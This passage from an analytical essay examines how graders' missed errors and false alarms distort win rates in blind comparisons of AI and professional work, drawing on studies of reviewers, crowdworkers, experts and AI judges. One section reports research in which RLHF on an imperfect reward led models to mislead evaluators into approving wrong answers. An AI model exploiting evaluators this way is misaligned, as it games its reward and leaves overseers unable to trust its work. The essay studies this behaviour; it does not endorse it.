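*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that covers both situations. It applies to a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. When these two error rates are equal, the formula reduces to the one for random flips, and the score moves towards 50%. When they differ, the score moves towards a different point. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones gives too high a score to any system whose true accuracy is below 75%. In the worked example, graders wrongly give the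 AI about 14% of the comparisons that the person should have won, and give the person about 2% of those that the AI should have won.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared miss

Adding graders helps against random votes because random mistakes tend to average out, but it helps much less when most graders overlook the same error. Suppose three graders would otherwise prefer the AI's budget, and each has a 40% chance of noticing the missing month. The chance that at least two notice is 35%, so a majority vote would catch the error less often than a single grader.

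Agreement between the graders doesn't reveal the problem either, because they agree fully whether they all miss the error or all notice it. With many graders, agreement by GDPval's measure would be 100% if none of them noticed the error, about 50% if half did, and 100% again if all did. More careful grading could therefore lower agreement at first.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, proves in general that any statistic built only from differences between raters' answers is the same whether or not the raters share an error. Each answer is modeled as the sum of the true value, an error shared by all the raters, and the rater's own error. Subtracting one rater's answer from another's removes both the true value and the shared error.

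Gun also tested this on 15,600 annual reports by US companies. Four AI models searched the same selected passages for numerical loan conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then changed whether conditions in attached loan contracts counted, a rule that applied to all four models. The share of reports each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. When two other AI models read a sample of the reports in full, they found a qualifying condition in an estimated 5% of the reports where all four had found none. A standard statistical method for inferring the truth from several raters' answers had put the chance that such a report contained one below 0.01%.

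All 16 shared misses in Gun's main sample came from rules common to the four models, such as which passages they were given to read. Human graders vary more than AI models running on identical instructions, but graders of the same GDPval task have the same files, a similar amount of time, and probably similar habits about what to check. The benchmark's 71% agreement therefore does not limit how many errors all of its graders could have missed.

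When errors are rare, a judge can agree with a trusted reference on most cases and still miss every error. In an example by Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge disagrees with clinicians about ten of 100 medical notes: it passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones. Agreement is 90% whether 50 of the notes are unsafe or only those five, but the judge catches 45 unsafe notes in the first case and none in the second. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also checking a random sample of the cases on which the judge and clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same error.

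Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between graders can give too low a figure. If two graders each find 50 errors and 41 are the same, a standard calculation puts the total at about 61 (50 × 50 ÷ 41). That calculation assumes that one grader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains why the same assumption often fails for medical tests, which may work in similar ways and may all do better on severe cases. Suppose there are really 100 errors, half of them easy (each grader finds 90%) and half hard (each finds 10%). Two graders would then produce the overlap above, and the estimate would leave out 39 errors.

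### Adding false alarms

So far graders have only missed errors. They can also report errors that aren't there. If a grader raises a decisive false alarm in a share f_A of the error-free AI deliverables and f_H of the error-free human ones, the chances of seeing an error become

α = a·d_A + (1 − a)·f_A
η = h·d_H + (1 − h)·f_H

Adding false alarms doesn't change the formula for W. A 5% false alarm rate on both sides lowers the worked example's win rate only from 58.1% to 57.7%. If graders raise false alarms only about AI work, perhaps because they recognise its style and distrust it, the same 5% rate lowers it to 55.8%. At a rate of about 12%, these false alarms would cancel out the missed errors and the win rate would be 52.4%, the same as with full detection, though many of the individual verdicts would still be wrong.

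Low false alarm rates matter more when real errors are rare, because there is much more correct work to flag by mistake. In the vaccine simulations, when just 1% of people without the disease were counted as cases, the typical estimated odds ratio was 1.08 to 1.38 times the true one, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

False alarms may also depend on how much a grader likes the work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed paid annotators some responses written for a different request. The instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms, so being off topic should not have counted as a factual error, but annotators reported more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of a response influences how they judge each kind of error. If professional graders do the same, they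 would raise more false alarms on untidy work than on well-presented work.

### Adding ties

If graders can declare ties, the value of s depends on how ties count. Suppose that when errors don't settle the comparison, graders prefer the AI half the time, declare a tie 20% of the time and prefer the person 30% of the time. A decisive error seen on only one side still settles the matter, so there are no ties in those cases. With the error and detection rates from the first example, the results are:

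| Treatment of ties | Observed | With full detection | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count clear wins only | 49.5% | 45.0% | 4.5 points |
| Count a tie as half a win | 58.1% | 52.4% | 5.7 points |
| Count a tie as a success | 66.7% | 59.8% | 6.9 points |
| Leave ties out | 59.8% | 52.8% | 7.0 points |

A win-or-tie rate is more inflated than a strict win rate because it also counts ties that should have been losses. All four ways of handling ties have some use. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes counting a tie as half a win, along with two older statistical models in which ties become more likely as the competitors get closer in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) leaves ties out because votes that pick a winner carry the most information per vote about which system people prefer. That is reasonable for that purpose, but in this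 example it makes the score most sensitive to the errors graders missed.

Rao and Kupper published one of the older models of ties in 1967. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), they thought that some judges express no preference because their perception is "not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. A missed error can produce a tie in much the same way, though the difference may be large.

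### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The formula treats an error in one deliverable as unrelated to an error in the other. In practice, a confusing assignment may lead both the AI and the person to make errors. In the extreme case, where every human error in the worked example falls on a task where the AI also makes one, the full-detection win rate rises to 54.0% because more comparisons have errors on both sides. If graders still notice each error independently, the observed rate is 58.6% and the inflation is 4.6 points. If the two sides never make errors on the same task, the inflation is 6.0 points. The independence assumption therefore doesn't matter much here, and it wouldn't matter at all if s were one half.

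A more serious simplification is that the model uses the same s whether or not the work contains an error. An AI that gets the total wrong may also have misunderstood the assignment and written a poor summary. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI answers to medical questions that clinicians marked as inaccurate or harmful also scored lower for reasoning and for handling uncertainty. Graders would often reject such work without noticing the main error. If s is 40% instead of 60% in comparisons where graders missed an error in the AI's work, the approximate inflation in the worked example falls from 6.0 points to 3.6.

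The formula also assumes that a visible error always decides the comparison when the other deliverable has none. That holds by definition for decisive errors, but a researcher who counts errors in real deliverables won't know in advance which are decisive. If only half of the counted errors on each side are decisive, the effective error rates are 10% and 5%, and the inflation drops from 5.7 points to 2.9.

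Elhassan and colleagues provide some evidence on how often clinicians choose the answer they consider more accurate. In about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians chose between two answers and rated each for accuracy. They chose the answer they rated more accurate in 61.0% of comparisons and the one they rated less accurate in 2.1%. In the rest, they rated the two equal. So when clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they chose the answer they rated more accurate about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was about 93%. These shares may be too high, since a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it as more accurate. They also include only differences that clinicians noticed. If a clinician overlooked a wrong dose, the oversight would affect both the choice and the rating.

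Polish is the biggest problem because it can change two inputs at once. Hosking and colleagues instructed AI models to write in either a confident or a cautious tone, and had separate groups of annotators rate quality and look for errors. Ratings of confidence and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers also checked 300 of the responses themselves. Judged against the researchers' labels, the annotators missed more factual errors in the confident responses than in the cautious ones. The annotators were crowdworkers, and tone may sway professionals less. But if the effect carries over to professionals, a confident tone raises s and lowers d_A.

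Suppose polish raises s from 0.6 to 0.7 and cuts the detection rate for AI errors from 40% to 20%, while the error rates stay the same. The observed win rate rises from 58.1% to 69.4%. The full-detection win rate also rises, from 52.4% to 59.8%, because graders may legitimately prefer clearer work. The gap between the two win rates grows from 5.7 points to 9.6.

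## How often graders miss errors in AI work and in human work

The formula for the win rate uses two detection rates, d_A for errors in AI work and d_H for errors in human work. There are good arguments for either rate being the lower one, and the experiments that come closest to measuring them tested very different errors. The common argument that d_A must be lower rests on four premises, each with some truth to it: AI prose reads well whether or not it is right, developers train models on human approval, AI work tends to be long, and people make the kind of slip that readers notice.

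### Why AI errors might be harder to notice

Untidy writing in a person's work can be a sign of errors in its content. An accountant who leaves typos in the covering note may have rushed the sums too. A language model's writing is equally clean whether its total is right or wrong, so it gives the reader less warning.

Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, compared a model's replies to patients with doctors' replies. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals judged ten replies from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. They rated the model's replies significantly higher for readability and empathy, but their ratings for accuracy and relevance did not differ significantly. Twenty replies are too few to show that the two sides were equally accurate, and GPT-3.5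 is an old model. Still, the result fits the idea that better-written replies are not necessarily more accurate. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who worked on a much larger study of patient messages, says that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

Some wrong AI answers do read worse than right ones, so graders still have some warning of errors. The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues also gave inaccurate AI answers lower marks for reasoning.

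Training on human approval could make errors harder to see by rewarding the ones people overlook. Lang and colleagues showed mathematically how this can happen, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested it with human evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a model's outputs with a reward meant to reflect what people want, then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After the model was trained on an imperfect reward, evaluators approved more of its wrong answers.

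The researchers then repeated the training, rewarding the model only if its answer was correct or, in the programming task, if its program passed every test. Its work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong work increased much less than before. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. This suggests that the problem came mainly from the gap between the reward and correctness.

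Developers can close that gap more easily for code that has tests than for a legal memo or a slide deck, where somebody has to judge whether the work is good. So the premise is more plausible for professional deliverables than for programming exercises. But the experiment dates from 2024, and it shows how d_A could fall without measuring how low it is for current systems.

Longer work is harder to check thoroughly in a limited time. If a GDPval grader split the average 109 minutes equally between a ten-page report and a thirty-page one, each page would get about five and a half minutes in the shorter report and less than two in the longer one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in hospital pilots, AI-drafted replies were generally longer than the clinicians' own. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes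 a comparison using 195 questions from a public online forum, in which health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's answers were also substantially longer. The extra text may have contained useful advice, but it also gave the evaluators more to check.

AI work isn't always longer than human work. In Kim and colleagues' study of scientific peer review, the human reviews were much longer than the AI ones. Length is also easy for developers to change. In their revised instructions, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to avoid extra verbosity.

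Typos and uneven formatting may well be easy to see, but few of them are decisive, which weakens the premise about human slips. A misspelt heading in the store's budget won't make a grader switch to the other file, so noticing it doesn't directly raise d_H, though it could do so indirectly by putting the grader on guard for worse mistakes. People's decisive errors, such as choosing the wrong method or misreading a contract, may be just as hard to see as an AI's.

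### Why AI errors might be easier to notice

Some AI failures are obvious. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to provide files promised in their responses. Even with the researchers' revised instructions, GPT-5 made egregious formatting errors in 64% of its PowerPoint files. Few professionals would hand in slides like that, and a grader can see the errors without checking any figures.

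Faults like these raise d_A, but developers can also see them and will fix them first. Under the revised instructions, the share of GPT-5 agents that looked at images of their own files rose from 15% to 97%. As developers fix the visible faults, the errors that remain are on average harder to see. Suppose an AI makes decisive errors in ten of every hundred deliverables. Five have missing files, which graders always notice, and five have wrong totals, of which graders notice one. The detection rate is 60%. If the developer fixes the missing files, the rate drops to 20%, even though graders miss four wrong totals, just as before. A fall in d_A therefore doesn't have to mean that any given type of AI error has become harder to notice.

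Graders may also recognise AI work and check it more suspiciously. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the health professionals correctly identified 73% of the GPT messages but only 50% of the doctors' messages, mistaking the other half for AI. If they had checked every message they took for AI work more strictly, they would have done so for 73% of the AI messages and 50% of the human ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. Recognition may be easier for long deliverables with a distinctive layout, or harder now that models write better than GPT-3.5 did.

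Omissions give neither AI nor human work a clear advantage. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the AI drafts in the Dartmouth study often skipped follow-up questions. A hurried doctor can leave out the same question, and a reader who doesn't think of it has no more reason to notice that it's missing from a human reply than from an AI one.

### What people catch when researchers plant errors

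Researchers can measure detection directly by seeding work with errors and counting how many the graders catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 US crowdworkers, who each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, the workers saw a figure "according to the AI" and marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, prepared these figures, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task.

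Workers caught 82% of the errors in which digits were mixed up or a value was misspelt, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the table but belonged to the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted, although those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. There were only ten tables, so each rate depends on very few examples, but the drop is large.

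A grader would probably not reach 77% on a professional deliverable. The workers had one figure to check against one table on the same screen. A grader looking for a misplaced number in a financial report may have to check dozens of figures and search several files, without being told which figure deserves attention.

Workers also reported false errors when they lacked relevant knowledge. In one table, the suggested figure was technically correct, but workers could only see why if they knew that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Most workers (79%) reported it as an error. Professionals should do better on questions within their own field, but a grader may still mistake an unfamiliar method for a wrong one.

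A week before the experiment, about 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. If GDPval's graders recognise AI work and distrust it, both d_A and the false alarm rate for AI work would probably rise.

Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did about as well on the remaining seven tables as workers who saw three right ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that a visible error makes a grader look harder for hidden ones, at least on short, repetitive tasks. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Asking workers to supply the right value whenever they reported an error led them to report fewer errors and miss more. Beck and colleagues see this as a tendency to avoid extra work,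 and graders face a similar temptation, since confirming a suspicious total means doing the sum again.

Some of the best evidence on human work comes from medical journals. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers over the course of the study, having inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Some reviewers received face-to-face training or a self-taught package between papers, but this had only a slight effect.

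The number of errors reported varied a good deal between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives an average of 2.58 and a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same chance of finding a given error, and had found each one independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been much more thorough than others, or much more willing to write down what they found.

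That second possibility led to a dispute in Times Higher Education. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment, none of 300 reviewers had reported more than five of eight planted errors. One of them explained her low count by saying she had told the journal that the paper could never be published, listed three fatal flaws and offered more if the editors wanted them. Richard Smith, the journal's editor at the time and a co-author of the 2008 study, rejected the idea that many reviewers had done the same and replied that most reviewers don't spot most errors.

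Both may be partly right. The 2008 trial found that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had pointed out its biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Among those who didn't reject it, the share was below 40% for every paper. Most of these reviewers therefore failed to report the major error that was noticed most often, and they can't have left it out because they already had enough reasons to reject the paper. This is close to the situation that matters for a win rate, in which a grader accepts a deliverable without mentioning a serious error.

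The 29% is a rate per error, though, and a comparison usually turns on whether the grader notices at least one decisive error in a deliverable. If a deliverable contains k such errors and the grader notices each independently with probability d, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is 29% for a paper with one error, 50% for two and 95% for nine. The true figure for nine would be lower, because less thorough reviewers tend to miss several errors at once. Still, a paper with a single serious error is much more likely to be accepted than a bad paper with many, because a reviewer can miss most of the errors in the bad paper and still find enough to reject it.

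Graders may notice faulty AI deliverables more often than faulty human ones even if each AI error is harder to spot, because an AI deliverable may contain more errors. Suppose a faulty AI deliverable typically contains three decisive errors, each with an independent 20% chance of being noticed, and a faulty human one contains a single error with a 40% chance. With these invented numbers, the grader would notice something wrong in 49% of the faulty AI deliverables and 40% of the faulty human ones. A study therefore has to count faulty deliverables as well as individual errors before its results can be used in the win-rate formula.

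### When experts check an AI's judgments

The *EduPanel* experiment tested people with more relevant knowledge than crowdworkers, but on a different kind of error. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the changes.

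After removing unsuitable cases, the researchers had 26 seeded errors. They counted an error as caught when an expert gave 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement. By that measure, the experts caught 44%, and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were about right. Detection increased with the size of the error:

| Change to the AI's score | Share of seeded errors caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
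| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts failed to object to 45% of four-point changes, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They had already scored the same video, and the researchers had kept only errors that could be verified by watching it. Some of the misses may have been milder than they appear, because an agreement rating of 3 out of 5 also counted as a miss, and the average rating for seeded errors was 2.73. The experts' own first scores also differed considerably, so they had reason to tolerate a score unlike theirs.

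Twelve experts objected to about 10% of correct scores, but these false alarms made up roughly four in ten of their objections because correct scores outnumbered wrong ones. The experts caught the error in about 137 of their 312 judgments of the 26 seeded errors, and raised about 96 false alarms in 960 judgments of correct scores. False alarms could make up an even larger share of objections in professional work with few errors.

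The experts seldom changed their scores after catching a serious error, but this low revision rate can't be used to estimate how often a grader in a blind comparison would switch verdicts after noticing a decisive error. A decisive error is, by definition, one that changes the verdict when the grader notices it.

One video in the experiment also contained an error that nobody had planted. It explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched it without AI help, though one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake. This is only one error, but the experts' task was much like that of a grader in a blind comparison, and their agreement would have looked like good evidence that the video was right.

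### What doctors' use of AI drafts adds

Hospitals are a more realistic setting because doctors read AI drafts before sending them to patients. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI replies with what the physicians would have written. They concluded that editing a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. According to Shryock, the faults that physicians had to catch before sending a message included irrelevant and inaccurate medical details.

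Researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without any editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Doctors would need to correct that 7%, but the figure doesn't show how often they do. If doctors caught 80% of the unsafe drafts, 1.4% of all messages would still go out unsafe. If they caught 40%, the figure would be 4.2%. In the hospital pilots covered by the scoping review, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. But the number of edited drafts is a poor measure of how often clinicians catch errors, because an edit may shorten a message or soften its tone and leave a wrong dose in place.

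### Why these rates don't settle which side gains

The human results come from settings that differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Who checked | What contained the errors | Share of errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | *BMJ* reviewers | Research papers by people | 29% to 33% of major errors | No rate given |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Single figures presented as AI suggestions | 31% to 82%, by type | 79% on one difficult table |
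| *EduPanel* | People with teaching experience | An AI judge's scores | 44% | 10% |

None of these experiments planted the same errors in AI and human work and had graders compare the two without knowing which was which. Such a test would show whether the source of the work affects how often graders miss errors. Without one, estimates of d_A and d_H have to come from different settings, and the gap between them may reflect differences in the errors, the checkers or the time available.

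Neither the 77% nor the 31% from the crowdworkers would be a good d_A to compare with the journal reviewers' 29% as d_H, because the crowdworkers had one number to check, while the reviewers had a whole paper in which the researchers had hidden nine methodological flaws. Using 77% would make AI errors seem far easier to catch than human errors, and using 31% would make the two rates nearly equal.

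The difference within a single experiment is more informative: the same people, on the same task, caught 82% of one type of error and 31% of another. The type of error may therefore affect detection more than who made it. If AI systems make fewer slips and more errors of interpretation than professionals do, d_A will be lower than d_H even if graders treat both sides alike. If they make the same mix of errors, d_A may be close to d_H. For now, it makes sense to calculate a corrected win rate with d_A both below and above d_H and check whether the conclusion changes.

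### Automated graders

An AI grader doesn't get tired or run short of time, but it has other limits. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run programs only in Python.

Agreement with experts doesn't measure how many errors a grader catches. If the experts had missed that the store's budget left out December, an automated grader that added up the column and correctly rejected the AI's version would have a lower agreement score. The 66% agreement rate therefore can't show whether the automated grader misses more or fewer errors than the experts do.

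Later results on the same tasks have the same limitation. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to compare AI deliverables with professionals' work on GDPval's public tasks. When they checked it against Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, any two of the three models gave exactly the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases. In 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), Gemini agreed with human experts about whether the AI had lost. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The scoring also differs from OpenAI's, so the 72% doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than the one built on GPT-5.

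Automated judges can make serious mistakes when they compare AI work with human work. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. The experts saw two unlabelled drafts on a topic they knew and chose the one they would rather use as a starting point. AI systems won 23.0% of the comparisons with human drafts in which the experts picked a winner (208 of 904). Zhao and colleagues then had an AI model, Qwen3-235B, judge a sample of 500 comparisons from the same platform.

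The ratings below work like chess ratings. A 400-point gap means the higher-rated side should win ten times as often as it loses.

| Draft | Rating from experts | Rating from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first among the ten sources, while the AI judge ranked them eighth. A human draft should beat one from GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time according to the experts' ratings, but almost never according to the judge's. Alibaba makes the judge and OpenAI makes GPT-5.2, so a model's preference for its own output can't explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues think the judge rated model-like fluency as quality.

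Checking Qwen3-235B against a second AI judge would have overstated how well it matched the experts. On overall usefulness, it agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 74.7% of the time but with the experts only 60.6% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86.1% of the time on usefulness, but only 55.6% of the time on which draft better supported its claims with citations, the quality closest to correctness. The two AI judges agreed 74.7% of the time on that question too.

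When the researchers showed the AI judge similar comparisons with the experts' verdicts, the correlation between its overall ranking and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Such examples teach a judge to share the experts' preferences, but they would also teach it to overlook whatever the experts had overlooked.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with an official examining committee in Polish public procurement law. Three models took the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. All three did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the part in which candidates write a judgment. The AI judges' marks often differed from the committee's. The researchers point out that average accuracy isn't enough in law, where a single wrong citation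 can undermine a decision.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) measured error detection directly by inserting 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and having two AI models review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the introduction and 2.25 times in the results, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge. A review got credit for an error only if it identified both its location and its nature.

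The models found 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% when also told to cross-check figures and claims. The *BMJ* reviewers gained much less from training, although the two results aren't directly comparable. Without the papers' figures, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Neither found any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

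Giving the models the figures made them worse at finding errors, and they gave higher scores. This is a concern for grading slide decks and reports, where charts may make work both more attractive and harder to check. Even without figures, the models scored papers generously. Their averages for all groups of papers were between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, while human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones.

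Alharbi tested open-weight models that are well behind the best current ones, and he didn't ask human reviewers to find the same errors. One of the two models had also proposed the errors and judged which reviews caught them, although a human check of 63 of its verdicts agreed with 92% of them. Current models can do better on some tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 60% of the misattributed numbers in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, but the researchers had already picked out each number for it, while a grader with two finished deliverables has to decide which numbers to check.

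## What happens when professional work is checked for correctness

A win rate is relative, so the work that graders prefer may still be wrong. Marking work against an answer key or a fixed standard measures its correctness independently of the competing work. This provides evidence about the model's a and h, the shares of AI and human deliverables with a decisive error. Estimating the undetected error shares, u_A and u_H, also requires finding out which of those errors graders miss.

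Several studies from 2026 did one or the other, with very different results. AI systems beat law professors three times out of four and outscored every accountant in one test, but they failed more than three quarters of the tasks in other studies.

### Law professors' preferences and harm flags

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) reports a blind comparison on contract law. Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers picked 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems answered all 40: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, which could draw on the casebook. The professors then judged 2,918 unlabelled pairs of answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. The AI answer won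 75.3% of the comparisons with a professor's answer, and even the judge who chose AI least often did so in 56% of cases.

The judges were told to consider doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, then go with their overall judgment, so they didn't mark the answers for correctness. They could also flag either or both answers as poor enough to harm a student's learning. Salinas and colleagues calculated the share of each answer's judges who flagged it. These shares averaged 3.5% for the AI systems and 12.1% for the professors, with individual professors ranging from 1% to nearly 40%.

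These flags are the study's closest equivalent to a separate rating of errors, and they favour the AI by more than three to one. But judges could flag only the faults they noticed, so the flags miss undetected errors. They are also a looser category than decisive errors, since a correct answer can still confuse a student.

If we treat the flagged faults as decisive errors that judges noticed, the model gives an underlying preference, s, of about 75%, almost the same as the win rate. The professors' visible faults therefore explain very little of the AI's lead.

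The flags don't settle how much missed errors changed the result, but they narrow the range. Suppose judges noticed half of the professors' harmful faults, so that 24.1% of human answers contained one and u_H was 12.1%. The outcome then depends on how many of the AI's faults they noticed:

| Illustrative d_A | AI answers with a harmful fault | u_A | Full-detection win rate | Effect on the published 75.3% |
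|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 76.4% | 1.0 point too low |
| 30% | 11.8% | 8.2% | 73.4% | 1.9 points too high |
| 10% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 58.6% | 16.7 points too high |

The AI would still win most comparisons in the last row, which looks unlikely because more than a third of the AI's answers on first-year doctrine would have to contain a harmful fault, and people who teach that doctrine would have to overlook nine in ten of those faults. The judges worked fast. In trial runs a comparison took an average of 45 seconds, enough to read two answers of about 90 words each but not to look up a case. But they saw all the pairs for one question in a row, and a wrong rule in a 90-word answer is easier to spot than a wrong formula in a workbook.

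The 12.1% comes from quick answers. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. These conditions resemble office hours, but the figure would be a poor estimate of h for a contract or a legal opinion. Unfamiliar questions don't seem to be the cause. Professors marked 14 of the 153 human answers as outside their course or as needing research, and leaving those out hardly changed the win rates.

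Salinas and colleagues also checked whether the judges were responding to style. Longer answers won more often, but length, tone, structure and the other features they measured predicted a lower AI win rate than they observed. The rest of the lead may come from better content, though none of those features measures whether an answer states the law correctly. They also tested whether the strongest professors saw flaws in the AI's answers that the others missed, and found no clear trend. But they measured strength by how often a professor's own answers won, so the test can't identify judges who are unusually good at catching errors.

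In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, co-author Sarath Sanga says the researchers relied on preference because other fields usually have a right answer, while in law "there often isn't" one. That is true of some of the questions, but the professors who wrote them labelled 24 of the 40 as having one clear answer or a narrow set of compatible ones, and supplied a model answer to every question. The researchers used those model answers to set the length of the AI's answers but didn't mark any answers against them.

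Agreement between judges is weak evidence that legal errors did not decide most votes. When two professors saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, which have no single right answer, and about 65% to 68% of the time on questions about cases, statutes and doctrine. If the professors had chosen mainly by spotting legal errors, they should have agreed more often where the law is clear.

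### Accountants marked against an answer key

The clearest evidence of human error comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests and training data for AI developers. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, to work through four month-end closes, in which a company settles its books for the month (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and submit a table of results. Graded against a list of criteria, the accountants averaged about 37%, and none of their unaided attempts scored much above 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

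Every human table had something wrong with it, so in the model's terms h was close to 100% on these tasks. All twenty AI attempts were clean, which puts a close to zero, though the true rate could be higher. An AI that made an error in 14% of its tables would still have about a 5% chance of producing twenty clean ones, and these twenty covered only four tasks.

If experts had compared the same tables blind and caught every error, the AI would have won almost every time. If they had noticed a fault in only half of the accountants' tables, and preferred the AI's work 60% of the time when they saw no error, the AI would have won 80% of the time. In that case u_H would be 50% and u_A about zero, and the missed errors would have made the AI look worse than it was.

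Graders might well miss many of these errors. Barton explains that the tasks contain requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a figure in the files that belongs in the accounts. An accountant who spent an hour or more in those files missed it, and another accountant grading the table could miss it for the same reason. A grader who did so might even conclude that the AI's correct total was wrong.

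The 37% doesn't measure how much of an accountant's ordinary work is right. Mercor's task writers had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, then simplified them for this study. The requirements built on one another, so one mistake could lose many points. If seven of the ten figures in a table depend on an invoice the accountant overlooked, the accountant scores 30%. The task writers had expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the participants did slightly better than the junior forecast. They had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. One of the task writers told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

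Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result. The tasks come from its own benchmark, APEX-Accounting, and a striking result advertises both the benchmark and the data Mercor sells. Barton acknowledges most of the limits, and says the tasks happened to test what models do best: searching files, following instructions closely and keeping track of details. The accountants' errors are still real, but these limits mean that h would be lower for routine work that a colleague reviews before it goes out.

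A model can lose most blind comparisons with professionals on one set of tasks and still be far more accurate than professionals on another. GPT-5 scored about 69% on Mercor's tasks, nearly twice the accountants' average, but GDPval's graders had preferred its work to a professional's in only 35.5% of comparisons. GDPval covers many other kinds of work, so this difference doesn't show that its graders overlooked human errors.

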